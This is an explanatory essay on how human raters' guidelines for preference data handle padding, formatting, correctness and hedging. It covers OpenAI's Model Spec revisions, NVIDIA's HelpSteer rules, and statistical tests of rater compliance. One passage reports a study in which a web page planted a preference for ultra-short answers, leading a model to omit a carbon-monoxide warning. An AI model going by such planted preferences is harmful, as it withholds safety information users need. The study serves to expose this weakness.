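OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override it and how. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that context alone can override defaults on tone and style, while only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity. The model may reply casually to someone who writes in slang, but it shouldn't infer from context that they want a comforting falsehood. This resembles ranking accuracy above style, but the levels determine whose wishes the model follows. A rater would still need a rule for choosing between an accurate but clumsy answer and a polished one with a mistake in it.

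OpenAI's latest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. The rules on redundant text and formatting were style guidance, so many of them have probably gone.

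The changes to style guidance went beyond length and layout. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had also cut back passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he objects to calling style. He considers the two versions similar overall. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness for raters, who need guidelines least when the answer is obvious.

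In March, OpenAI had hinted at one reason for dropping such rules, which was that some of them made up for the limitations of earlier models. For example, OpenAI had advised models to show their working on hard calculations before giving an answer, and newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Raters may still need a rule that models no longer need, because their habits don't improve with each model release.

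Letting style follow people's preferences also leaves open how OpenAI learns what they prefer. Users can ask for brevity directly, but preferences inferred from comparisons of responses may carry the same bias toward length as Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI does not let preferences decide factual matters. Newsroom America reports that the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) discusses this rule alongside growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. But the October 2025 version already had a rule against flattery, so the rule did not first appear in 2026 in response to that criticism.

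It is unclear whether raters still work from the Spec. The overview of the October 2025 version does not mention them. In March 2026 OpenAI named employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the intended readers, and described the Spec as largely a simplified account of more detailed internal work. It also chose to leave out most details of how it trains models. These statements do not withdraw the 2024 plan, and raters may well use a separate internal text that agrees with the Spec. Such a text could still contain a strict rule on padding that the public document no longer has, so the October 2026 changes are weak evidence of what OpenAI's raters now read.

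### Revisions in the middle of a project

Published versions also miss the small changes that accumulate while raters are working. Mercor, a data vendor, describes the usual method in *Writing great instructions*. Raters and researchers find many problems and edge cases early on, and someone records them in a spreadsheet called a clarification tracker. Raters add questions by editing the spreadsheet or submitting a form, and the people in charge at the vendor and the customer discuss them and reply.

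A rule about padding could easily begin with a rater asking whether a correct answer with three unnecessary paragraphs should lose to a correct answer without them. If the customer says yes, the project has a length rule that isn't in the original guideline. Mercor warns against leaving such decisions in a chat channel, where new raters will struggle to find them, and recommends keeping distinct versions, such as numbered ones, instead of endlessly editing one shared document.

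Versioned guidelines would also help researchers. To test whether a new rule changed raters' choices, a company has to know which wording each rater had seen on the day of each comparison. If the new rule arrived by chat and some raters missed it, the "after" group will include people still following the old rule, and the measured effect will be too small.

Outsiders rarely get either the versions of the instructions or the ratings. One reason, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, is that complex contracts with data providers often cover the preference data. A laboratory that wanted to publish might need its vendor's consent.

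### The kinds of change compared

The documents differ in which problems they address.

| Document | Order of criteria | Padding | Checking facts | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT evaluations, 2022 | Truthfulness and harmlessness usually above helpfulness | Rambling counts as unhelpful | No rule in the excerpt | Evading a false premise counts as misleading |
| Lambert, 2023 | None | No rule | Light research, or skip the task | No rule |
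| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Levels of authority, for the model | Redundant text counts against an answer | Search when knowledge may be out of date | Ranking from confident right to confident wrong |

Reordering the criteria affects only pairs in which they conflict. If 20 out of 100 pairs include one answer with an error that raters can spot, putting truthfulness first can change at most those 20 verdicts. Any preference for longer answers will still influence the other 80 as before.

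An instruction that names padding as a fault applies to those 80 pairs, but raters still have to recognise padding, and "overly long" sets no threshold. Examples like the piano tuners give raters something to reason from. They also guard against the opposite mistake of rewarding an answer for leaving out its explanation.

Requiring fact checks helps raters spot more errors, so it makes ranking truth above other criteria more effective, but the company has to pay for the extra time. Lambert's option of letting raters skip unfamiliar tasks is cheaper and prevents some uninformed guesses. However, it leaves less data on specialised subjects, where fluent wrong answers are hardest to catch. Worse, raters can skip a task only when they realise they don't know enough.

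Checking answers matters even more when raters are told to reward stated uncertainty. Raters who have verified both answers can apply OpenAI's ranking directly, but those who haven't may just start favoring modest answers over confident ones. A model trained on their ratings could then learn to add "I think" to answers it has every reason to be sure of.

The remaining approach is to give style its own scale. NVIDIA's raters scored verbosity separately from correctness. OpenAI had used separate scales for another purpose in 2022, when evaluating offensive language. Raters scored how toxic each text was from 0 to 2 and how naturally it continued the user's opening from 1 to 7 before ranking the texts. Separate scales are meant to keep raters from counting a quality again in the overall verdict after they have scored it. Raters can still do so, and separate ratings made little difference to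 the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study.

The writers gave practical reasons: to waste less time and money, make behaviour predictable, reduce excessive refusals and improve judgment in new situations. OpenAI also lists public feedback and problems seen during development among the usual causes of changes to the Spec, and those problems could have included measured wordiness. No document here links such a measurement to a particular change in raters' instructions.

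## How does a rewritten guideline decide between two answers?

NVIDIA's guideline for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset is one of the few published guidelines that give raters both a priority order and a rule against padding. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues print the rules with four worked examples. Together, these show that the choice between two answers depends heavily on where the length rule ranks, because a rater can follow every instruction and still choose the padded answer.

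### The four criteria

Raters compare two answers on instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. When the criteria point to different answers, "trade-offs should favor higher priority characteristics".

Instruction following covers everything the user asked for, including what they only implied. In NVIDIA's example, a user wants a five-day itinerary for Portugal with a focus on surfing. Raters check that the answer is an itinerary, covers five days, stays in Portugal and includes a lot of surfing, and they give the core request the most weight. A request for a particular format, such as a table, also counts as an instruction. Requests for a particular length presumably do too, though NVIDIA doesn't mention them.

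Correctness covers accuracy and completeness. Raters should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact, and should treat a misleading or incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one. They should prefer the answer that objects to a false premise in the question, or the one that expresses uncertainty when the question has no definite answer.

Formatting matters when the user hasn't requested a format. An itinerary split by day is well formatted, and so is an answer with a sensible table that the user didn't ask for. NVIDIA wanted the vendor's software to display tables and lists properly, so that raters would see the finished layout.

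Padding comes up only under clarity, the lowest criterion. Raters prefer answers that are easier to understand, better written, or clearer because of an explanation or introduction. They penalise verbosity and irrelevant information, so they have to decide whether an introduction makes an answer clearer or only pads it.

### Three strengths and a tie-break

Raters also record how much better the winner is:

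- "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of taste. Raters may use it only if the answers are equal on instruction following and correctness.
- "Better" is for a clear winner over an answer that is still acceptable, such as two correct answers of which one is clearer or better formatted.
- "Much better" is for a significant difference, such as a correct answer against an incorrect one.

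Raters can also reject both answers. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving.

The tie-break appears under "slightly better". A rater who considers two answers tied on all four criteria should choose the shorter one. Raters cannot declare a tie, so without this rule they would fall back on habit, which often favours length. But the rule applies only to such ties, which must be rare when one answer is much longer than the other.

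Combining the votes makes the tie-break even weaker. NVIDIA took the three most similar scores for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. If two raters slightly prefer the shorter answer and one slightly prefers the longer, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, and the pair drops out of training. When all three preferences are slight, the reward model learns from the pair only if the raters agree.

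### A plain answer against a padded one

Suppose a user asks how baking soda differs from baking powder and whether one can replace the other, and gets two answers. The plain answer explains in 120 words that soda needs an acidic ingredient to work, that powder already contains an acid, and that a cook replacing soda with powder needs about three times as much. The table answer has 320 words. It gives the same facts, puts the differences in a neat table, and adds a paragraph on the history of baking powder and another on unblocking drains.

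Both answers do what the user asked, and the rater looks up the ratio and finds both correct. A table suits a comparison, so the table answer does better on formatting. The plain answer does better on clarity because it leaves out the history and the drains, which are irrelevant. Formatting ranks above clarity, so the rater follows the rules and picks the table answer despite noticing the padding.

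Now suppose the longer answer keeps its irrelevant paragraphs but makes the same comparison in ordinary prose. Formatting no longer separates the two answers, so the rater decides on clarity and picks the plain one.

Other changes to the original pair give other verdicts:

| Change | What decides | Winner | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Formatting | Table answer | Slightly better or better |
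| The table becomes ordinary paragraphs | Clarity | Plain answer | Slightly better or better |
| The user asks for fewer than 150 words | Instruction following | Plain answer | Better or much better |
| The table answer says to swap equal amounts | Correctness | Plain answer | Much better |
| The plain answer leaves out the ratio | Correctness, because it is incomplete | Table answer | Better |
| Both have the table, and neither has irrelevant detail | Tie-break | Shorter answer | Slightly better |

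These verdicts assume that any lead on a higher criterion decides the comparison. NVIDIA's wording could also mean that higher criteria merely count for more. Suppose the four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the table answer is one point better on formatting (weight 2) but three points worse on clarity (weight 1). Its net score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the plain answer wins. If the table answer were only one point worse on clarity, it would win by 2 − 1 = 1.

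One of NVIDIA's rules about strength fits the softer reading better. It allows an answer that misses some instructions to be "better" than one that is wrong, even though instruction following ranks above correctness. Two careful raters could therefore read the same page and disagree about which baking answer is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions stated when a lower criterion could outweigh a higher one, but NVIDIA's published text has no general rule for this.

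Raters are unlikely to learn to penalize length from NVIDIA's worked examples. In one, two answers correctly explain photosynthesis, one in about 250 words with numbered stages and bullet points, the other in about 120 words of plain prose. The longer answer is rated "slightly better" for its style and formatting and, in the sample justification, for its additional facts as well. In another, a 50-word answer about renewable energy is rated "better" than a 43-word one because of its additional information. The shorter answer wins in a third example, but only because the longer one uses capital letters where the user asked for lower case and contains false statements about respiration. No answer in the published examples loses because of padding, though some of the unpublished examples may have covered it.

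### Where the rules leave gaps

Raters can still reward length through correctness, which is two places above the rule against padding. They must count an incomplete answer as less correct, but NVIDIA doesn't define completeness. Suppose the table about baking includes shelf life and the plain answer doesn't. A rater could call the plain answer incomplete, and the table answer would then win on correctness. The verdict would also have to be at least "better", since "slightly better" requires equal correctness. A longer answer nearly always contains something the shorter one lacks, so a rater who likes long answers can usually find a reason to call the shorter one incomplete.

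Dropping completeness from the guideline would be worse, because short answers can leave out things that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five AI models on 100 everyday decisions while varying what each model remembered about the user. When the memory included a preference for short, simple answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out critical information in 64% of its answers, compared with 16% otherwise. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure rose from 4% to 14%. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In a related test, a web page had planted a preference for very short answers with no warnings. When a user with an attached garage then asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied only "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention carbon monoxide. A rater who checked that reply only for errors might well find nothing wrong with it.

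Cahyono's benchmark also defines information as critical if it changes the user's decision or protects the user, and as optional if it is accurate but safe to drop. NVIDIA's guideline could use this definition. By that test, the ratio for replacing soda is critical and the shelf life is probably optional.

NVIDIA's 2025 guideline for HelpSteer3-Preference is somewhat more precise. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, raters ticked a box if "key information" was missing, and could give full marks for correctness only if the answer included every necessary detail. They also had to judge mistakes by their effect rather than their number. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should be rated above one that names England and gets both right.

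Putting instruction following above correctness creates a different problem. Suppose a user asks for the exact population of a small village. One answer gives an invented figure, and the other says it has no reliable number. A rater who applies this order strictly would choose the invented figure because it does what the user asked, without considering whether it is true. NVIDIA's rule favouring expressions of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because it is part of the correctness criterion and applies only to questions with no definite answer.

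The strength scale can also reward formatting too heavily. Raters can mark an answer "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting, the same strength as for a correct answer over an incorrect one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got their most accurate reward model by counting "much better" pairs three times as heavily as "slightly better" ones. With that weighting, a preference based on layout can count as much as one based on correctness, and three times as much as a "slightly better" tie-break in favour of the shorter answer. NVIDIA could have prevented this by capping formatting differences at "better", but the 2025 guideline still allows "much better".

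That guideline does treat the baking answers differently. It puts formatting and irrelevant detail under the same criterion, so raters can weigh the table directly against the two useless paragraphs. However, it also puts overall helpfulness first, so a rater's general impression, which length can influence, comes before any specific criterion. Its tie-break is also less clear, because in one passage raters may use length to break a tie in either direction, while in another they must choose the shorter answer.

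### When a rule against length goes too far

A company could fix the baking example by moving the padding rule higher, but a strong rule against length can punish useful detail. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar overcorrection in reward models. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. They checked how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one of ordinary length. An older model did so more often when the correct solution was long, but several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, did so less often. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' result to the effort to remove the old bias.

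A penalty on length can also make answers more confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as answers grew longer. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Confidence probably rose because hedges take up words, so the penalty discourages them.

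Neither experiment involved raters, but people could make the same mistake. "This varies by country" looks like padding to a rater searching for words to cut, but a user asking about tax may need it. A guideline that targets both length and overconfidence should therefore state that a useful qualification is not padding.

NVIDIA used a safer brevity reward when training a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the shortest could earn a bonus only if their quality scores were among the highest in the group. This resembles the tie-break for raters but doesn't require an exact tie. Under an equivalent rule, raters would choose the shorter answer whenever both fully meet the user's need. The shorter baking answer would then win, as it should. The drawback is that raters would ignore real differences between two good answers, such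 as when one is explained much more clearly.

### When a rule for uncertainty goes too far

NVIDIA limits its preference for uncertainty to questions that have no definite answer. The limit makes sense, but raters may find it hard to apply. A rater who searches for ten minutes and finds nothing can't easily tell whether the answer is unknown or just hard to find. If they assume it is unknown, they will rate a vague answer above a correct one.

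Hedging is a poor guide to quality on ordinary factual questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64% of language models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging scored 0.56 for how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A rater who rewarded hedges on such questions would often reward the worse answer.

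The study also included questions that left out information the model needed. Raters would have good reason to prefer an answer that pointed this out, but of the 471 answers that attempted such a question, only 27 stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

Misplaced hedges can also make people reject correct information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared an AI partner that hedged only when it was wrong with one that hedged according to its own estimate of uncertainty. When the AI hedged only its wrong statements, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When it relied on its own estimates, acceptance of the correct statements it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The drop across all correct statements was smaller and not statistically significant, so the overall effect of misplaced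 hedging is uncertain.

A model can stop answering altogether if training penalizes mistakes too heavily. In an experiment from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model scored 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering scores better on average than declining only when λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*). The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was 2.34. After 100 training steps with a penalty at 80% of the threshold, it declined 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

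*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests setting λ by the stakes, for example at 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A model should answer only if its confidence is above 50% for the homework and above 99% for the diagnosis. Raters make a similar choice when they decide how strongly to prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident error. NVIDIA's guideline has no instruction to vary that strength with the stakes.

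### Should the right length depend on the question?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a uniform correction for length must fail because questions call for different amounts of detail. "Explain to me like I'm five" invites a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a direct one. Their reward model gives each answer *y* to a question *x* the score

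$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

where *q* is a score for quality, ℓ is a score for length, and *w* is a weight that depends only on the question. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two uniform corrections, using raters' choices from WebGPT. One correction, called Bal, balances the training data by length, and the other, called Odin, separates length from quality inside the model.

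| Reward model | Agreement with raters | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Bal | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The uniform corrections made fewer errors on one group of pairs and many more on the other. The adaptive model did best overall, but by only one percentage point over the ordinary one. GPT-4o also compared assistants trained with these reward models. Against the assistant from the ordinary model, the one from the adaptive model won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while the one from Bal won 25% and lost 45%.

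These results support flexibility less than they seem to. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without examining the questions. A model that favours length will do well on pairs where the longer answer won. The raters may also have been biased towards length, and a reward model that agrees with them more often may be copying that bias.

The right length also depends on the user. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers. People who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But people's general priorities, such as factual accuracy or creativity, didn't predict how they weighted length. Personal information of any kind improved predictions of their choices by at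 most 0.13 percentage points. So raters are unlikely to guess how much detail an unknown user likes, but they can enforce an explicit request for brevity.

NVIDIA's 2025 guideline takes the flexible approach to scoring verbosity, so two answers with the same number of words can get different scores. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and explains the answer is verbose. A flexible rule helps keep raters who have learned only that shorter is better from marking down long lists, worked calculations and safety warnings.

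The case for a strict rule is that the company is trying to correct raters' judgment about length, so the guideline shouldn't rely on that judgment. If it asks for "appropriate" length, a rater who enjoys detail will find that most questions deserve it. A strict rule also makes disagreements easier to settle, because a supervisor can show that a rater ignored an instruction to choose the shorter of two tied answers, but would struggle to prove that a rater misjudged what was appropriate.

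A guideline can combine judgment with fixed rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar mixture of background values and explicit rules, on the grounds that different parts of a model's behaviour need different handling. Before reading either answer, raters could use judgment to decide what the user needs, then apply a fixed rule that anything else counts against an answer. Cahyono tried a comparable procedure on AI models. In four of five models, having the model list the essential points before shortening its answer restored more of the missing content than a one-line instruction not to leave out important information.

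For the baking question, the list would contain the difference between the two ingredients and the ratio for swapping them. Both answers cover these points, and the table makes the difference easier to see. The paragraphs about history and drains help with neither point, so they count against the longer answer. The rater would still need to know whether a helpful table outweighs two useless paragraphs, and a company that wants less padding should give irrelevant text more weight than formatting.

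## How can one tell whether raters followed an instruction?

Raters comply with a rule against padding if they choose the shorter answer whenever the longer one adds nothing useful. Ordinary preference data doesn't record whether the longer answer added anything useful, so researchers must estimate compliance indirectly, and every method misses something.

### Length in ordinary preference data

The easiest measures are the correlation between an answer's length and its score, and how often raters choose the longer answer. Neither shows whether the longer answer was better. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, which could mean that they cared about quality, length, or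 both.

A lack of correlation between the length gap and raters' accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't rule out length bias. The lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (over 960 words), which gave no sign of a bias that grew with the gap. But when Yang and colleagues later reversed which document was longer, the lawyers' choices changed a great deal. They may have responded to which document was longer, regardless of the size of the gap.

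Small samples can also hide a bias. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tested people's judgments of 500 pairs of stories for length bias, found no statistically significant effect, and concluded that the raters did not systematically prefer longer or shorter stories. But if the test used all 500 judgments, split evenly between longer and shorter stories, its margin of error was about nine percentage points, so the raters could still have had a modest bias. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a stricter approach, which sets a range of effects small enough to ignore and then checks that the whole margin of error falls within it. One common range would allow raters to choose the longer of two equally good answers between 45.5% and 54.5% of the time.

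### A regression with an interaction term

Researchers can try to separate length from quality with a logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds of choosing answer A, which are 0 when A has a 50% chance of winning and positive when its chance is higher:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}=\beta_Q\,\Delta Q+\beta_L\,\Delta L+\delta\,(\Delta L\times N)$$

Here ΔQ is A's quality minus B's, ΔL is A's length minus B's, and N is 0 for judgments under the old guideline and 1 for judgments under the new one. The last term, called an interaction, gives length a weight of β_L under the old guideline and β_L + δ under the new one, so δ estimates how much the preference for length changed. A negative δ means that raters favored longer answers less under the new guideline.

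*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used such a term to study bold text in about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. When people voted after a single message, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30.1% better odds of winning. After several messages, the advantage was 7.4%. The interaction is therefore ln(1.074) − ln(1.301), or about −0.19. But users chose whether to continue a conversation, so Zilinskas and colleagues do not conclude that longer conversations made people care less about bold text. A negative δ for a new guideline needs the same caution if anything else changed when the guideline did.

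The estimate also depends on how well ΔQ captures quality. If ΔQ leaves out completeness, the estimated effect of length will be too large, because it will include the raters' preference for complete answers. Using the raters' own quality scores makes the estimate too small, because a rater who likes a long answer may also mark it as more accurate. Separate experts should therefore score quality, preferably without seeing the raters' choices.

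Raters' own scores are more useful for finding contradictions. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two medical answers and also scored both for accuracy and harmlessness. They counted how often the chosen answer had the lower score. If a guideline puts accuracy first, raters who choose the answer they scored as less accurate would clearly breach it. This check would miss raters who adjust their scores to match their preference.

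The weight of length can also fall because raters have become careless. A rater who starts guessing relies less on length, but also less on quality. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) describes a test for a similar problem. Listeners compared the same synthetic voices under two different questions, and the researchers checked whether the voices' strengths under one question were proportional to those under the other, as they would be if listeners had merely chosen more consistently under one question. The equivalent precaution for a guideline is to add a term for ΔQ × N. If the weights of length and quality both shrink by half, the raters have probably become less consistent, and the new rule may not have changed their taste for length.

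### Pairs with the same content

Even a careful regression relies on answers that differ in many ways at once. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) avoid this problem in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, by using pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. They use these pairs to train reward models, but a company could show similar pairs to raters.

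Yang and colleagues did something close to this with the lawyers. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs that they had judged before the change. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If quality adds Q to a 50% chance of winning, and length adds L before the reversal and subtracts it afterwards, then

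$$0.50+Q+L=0.703 \qquad 0.50+Q-L=0.437$$

This gives L ≈ 13 points and Q ≈ 7 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage. The calculation assumes that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. Yang and colleagues warn that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so some of the apparent length bias may have been good judgment.

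Padding an answer without adding information avoids that problem, although it may change the answer's fluency or style, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes. Padded pairs also can't show whether a rater dislikes padding or just prefers short answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, addresses this by adding pairs that contain a full answer and a truncated one. A rater who understands the rule should reject both the padded answers and the truncated ones.

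For assertiveness, the test pairs make the same claim in more and less confident words. Researchers should first check that people notice the difference. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) did this by asking participants which of two versions of a scientific finding was more confident. Under a ranking like OpenAI's, a compliant rater prefers the confident wording when the claim is true and the hedged wording when it is false. The pairs therefore need to include both true and false claims, because raters who always choose the hedge would appear to comply if every claim were false.

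### How certain is a fall of 15 points?

Suppose a company collects 200 judgments of padded pairs under its old guideline, and raters choose the padded answer 120 times, or 60%. Under the new guideline, raters make 200 judgments of the same pairs and choose the padded answer 90 times, or 45%. The preference for padding has fallen by 15 percentage points. If every judgment is independent, the standard error of that difference is

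$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{200}}\approx0.049$$

The approximate 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or 5 to 25 points. In the regression, the padded answer has ΔQ = 0 and ΔL = 1. Its log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.20, so δ is about −0.61.

The 45% measures compliance, because the rule calls for the plain answer every time. Raters still broke it in 90 of 200 judgments, about as often as if they had chosen at random. The fall measures only how much their behaviour changed.

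The interval is also too narrow if each rater judged many pairs. Suppose ten raters judged 20 pairs each under the old guideline, and ten others judged 20 each under the new one. A rater who enjoys detail will tend to choose the padded answer, so that rater's 20 choices provide less information than 20 choices by different people. If *m* is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's judgments, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1, that factor is 2.9, and the margin of error grows from about 10 points to 16.5. The interval now runs from −1.5 to 31.5 points, so the new guideline may have had no effect.

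The lawyers' judgments show the same problem in real data. Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the 26.7-point fall by repeatedly resampling lawyers, keeping each lawyer's judgments together, and got an interval of 11 to 41 points. Treating every judgment as independent would have given about 19 to 34. Researchers can also fit a regression with a separate term for each rater's habits. Both methods require a record of who made each judgment. Compar:IA's public data has no such record, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not check for repeated votes by the same person.

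Small effects are much harder to establish. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that slight preferences for particular words would take an extraordinary number of ratings to detect. In the padding example, detecting a two-point fall as clearly as the 15-point fall would take about 11,000 independent judgments under each guideline.

### Gold items and written reasons

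Companies also check raters with gold items, which are test comparisons with a known right answer. The main difficulty, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), is that raters can legitimately prefer different answers, so many comparisons have no right one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that gold items should have very certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. In an experiment with 90 raters, such items separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks like "Please select the first option".

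Liu and colleagues chose as gold items the comparisons on which a reward model was most certain. This method could fail to test a rule against padding, because a reward model that favours length may be most certain when the longer answer wins. Raters could then pass by choosing the longer answer. Pairing an answer with a padded copy of itself makes a better gold item, since the guideline determines which should win.

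A rater can also score well on gold items overall while failing to follow one rule. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that a trained team of raters averaged 91% accuracy on items that more experienced raters had also judged. If only nine in 100 gold items tested padding, a rater could get all nine wrong and still score 91%.

Raters' written reasons may not show whether they followed an instruction, because people can easily write reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described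 Lucifer as a planet.

The experiment shows that a plausible reason is weak evidence of how someone decided. It does not show that raters' reasons are usually false, and some participants wrote reasons that still fitted their original choice. Written reasons are more useful for finding misunderstandings, such as when a rater describes a necessary safety warning as padding.

### Why agreement is not compliance

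Many projects report inter-rater agreement as a sign of quality. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that consistent agreement suggests a shared understanding of the guideline. The most common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. The correction can be large. In *BAIT* (2026), two people looked for one cognitive bias in 50 news articles and agreed on 45 of them. Because both rarely found it, chance would have produced 87% agreement, and kappa was only 0.23.

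Kappa corrects for chance but not for a bias that raters share. Suppose two raters judge padded pairs independently, with the padded answer on the left half the time:

| How often each rater chooses the padded answer | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 |

Raters who nearly always break the rule agree exactly as often as raters who nearly always follow it. If a new guideline gradually moved raters from breaking the rule to following it, agreement would fall before it recovered. A company that tracked only kappa might therefore withdraw a guideline that was working.

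A rater who gives the same answer twice may still not have followed the instruction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the company did not mean to ask. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends also checking whether ratings track things they should not, which in this case would include length. None of the practitioners interviewed for that study reported doing so.

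### Comparing the old and new text fairly

Every measure so far can show that two sets of judgments differ without showing that the guideline caused the difference. Raters' standards can drift even when their instructions stay the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies a rhetorical habit in research papers. One person labelled 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. If a new guideline had been introduced between the batches, it would have seemed to nearly double the rate.

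If raters judge the same answers under the old and new guidelines, differences between the answers can't explain a change in their ratings. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a similar design in a study of advertising in AI answers, where people judged the same comparisons with and without a label on the advertisement. But if everyone uses the old guideline first, practice, fatigue and drift can still affect the result.

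Random assignment separates the effect of a new guideline from other differences between datasets. The company picks a set of answer pairs, randomly gives half its raters the old guideline and half the new one, and has both groups judge the same pairs during the same weeks. Differences in skill or taste between the groups are then due to chance, and the margin of error accounts for them. Datasets collected one after the other can differ in ways unrelated to the guideline, and making them larger does not remove those differences.

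The company should give each rater the same version of the guideline for every task, since someone who has read the new rule can't forget it on tasks that come with the old text. It should also keep the two groups in separate chat channels so that raters don't pass the rule on. When comparing results, it should count all raters in their assigned group, including those who never opened the new guideline. Raters who read it carefully may have been more careful from the start, and comparing only them with the old group would make the new text look more effective than it is.

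## Did ratings change when NVIDIA's HelpSteer guidelines were rewritten?

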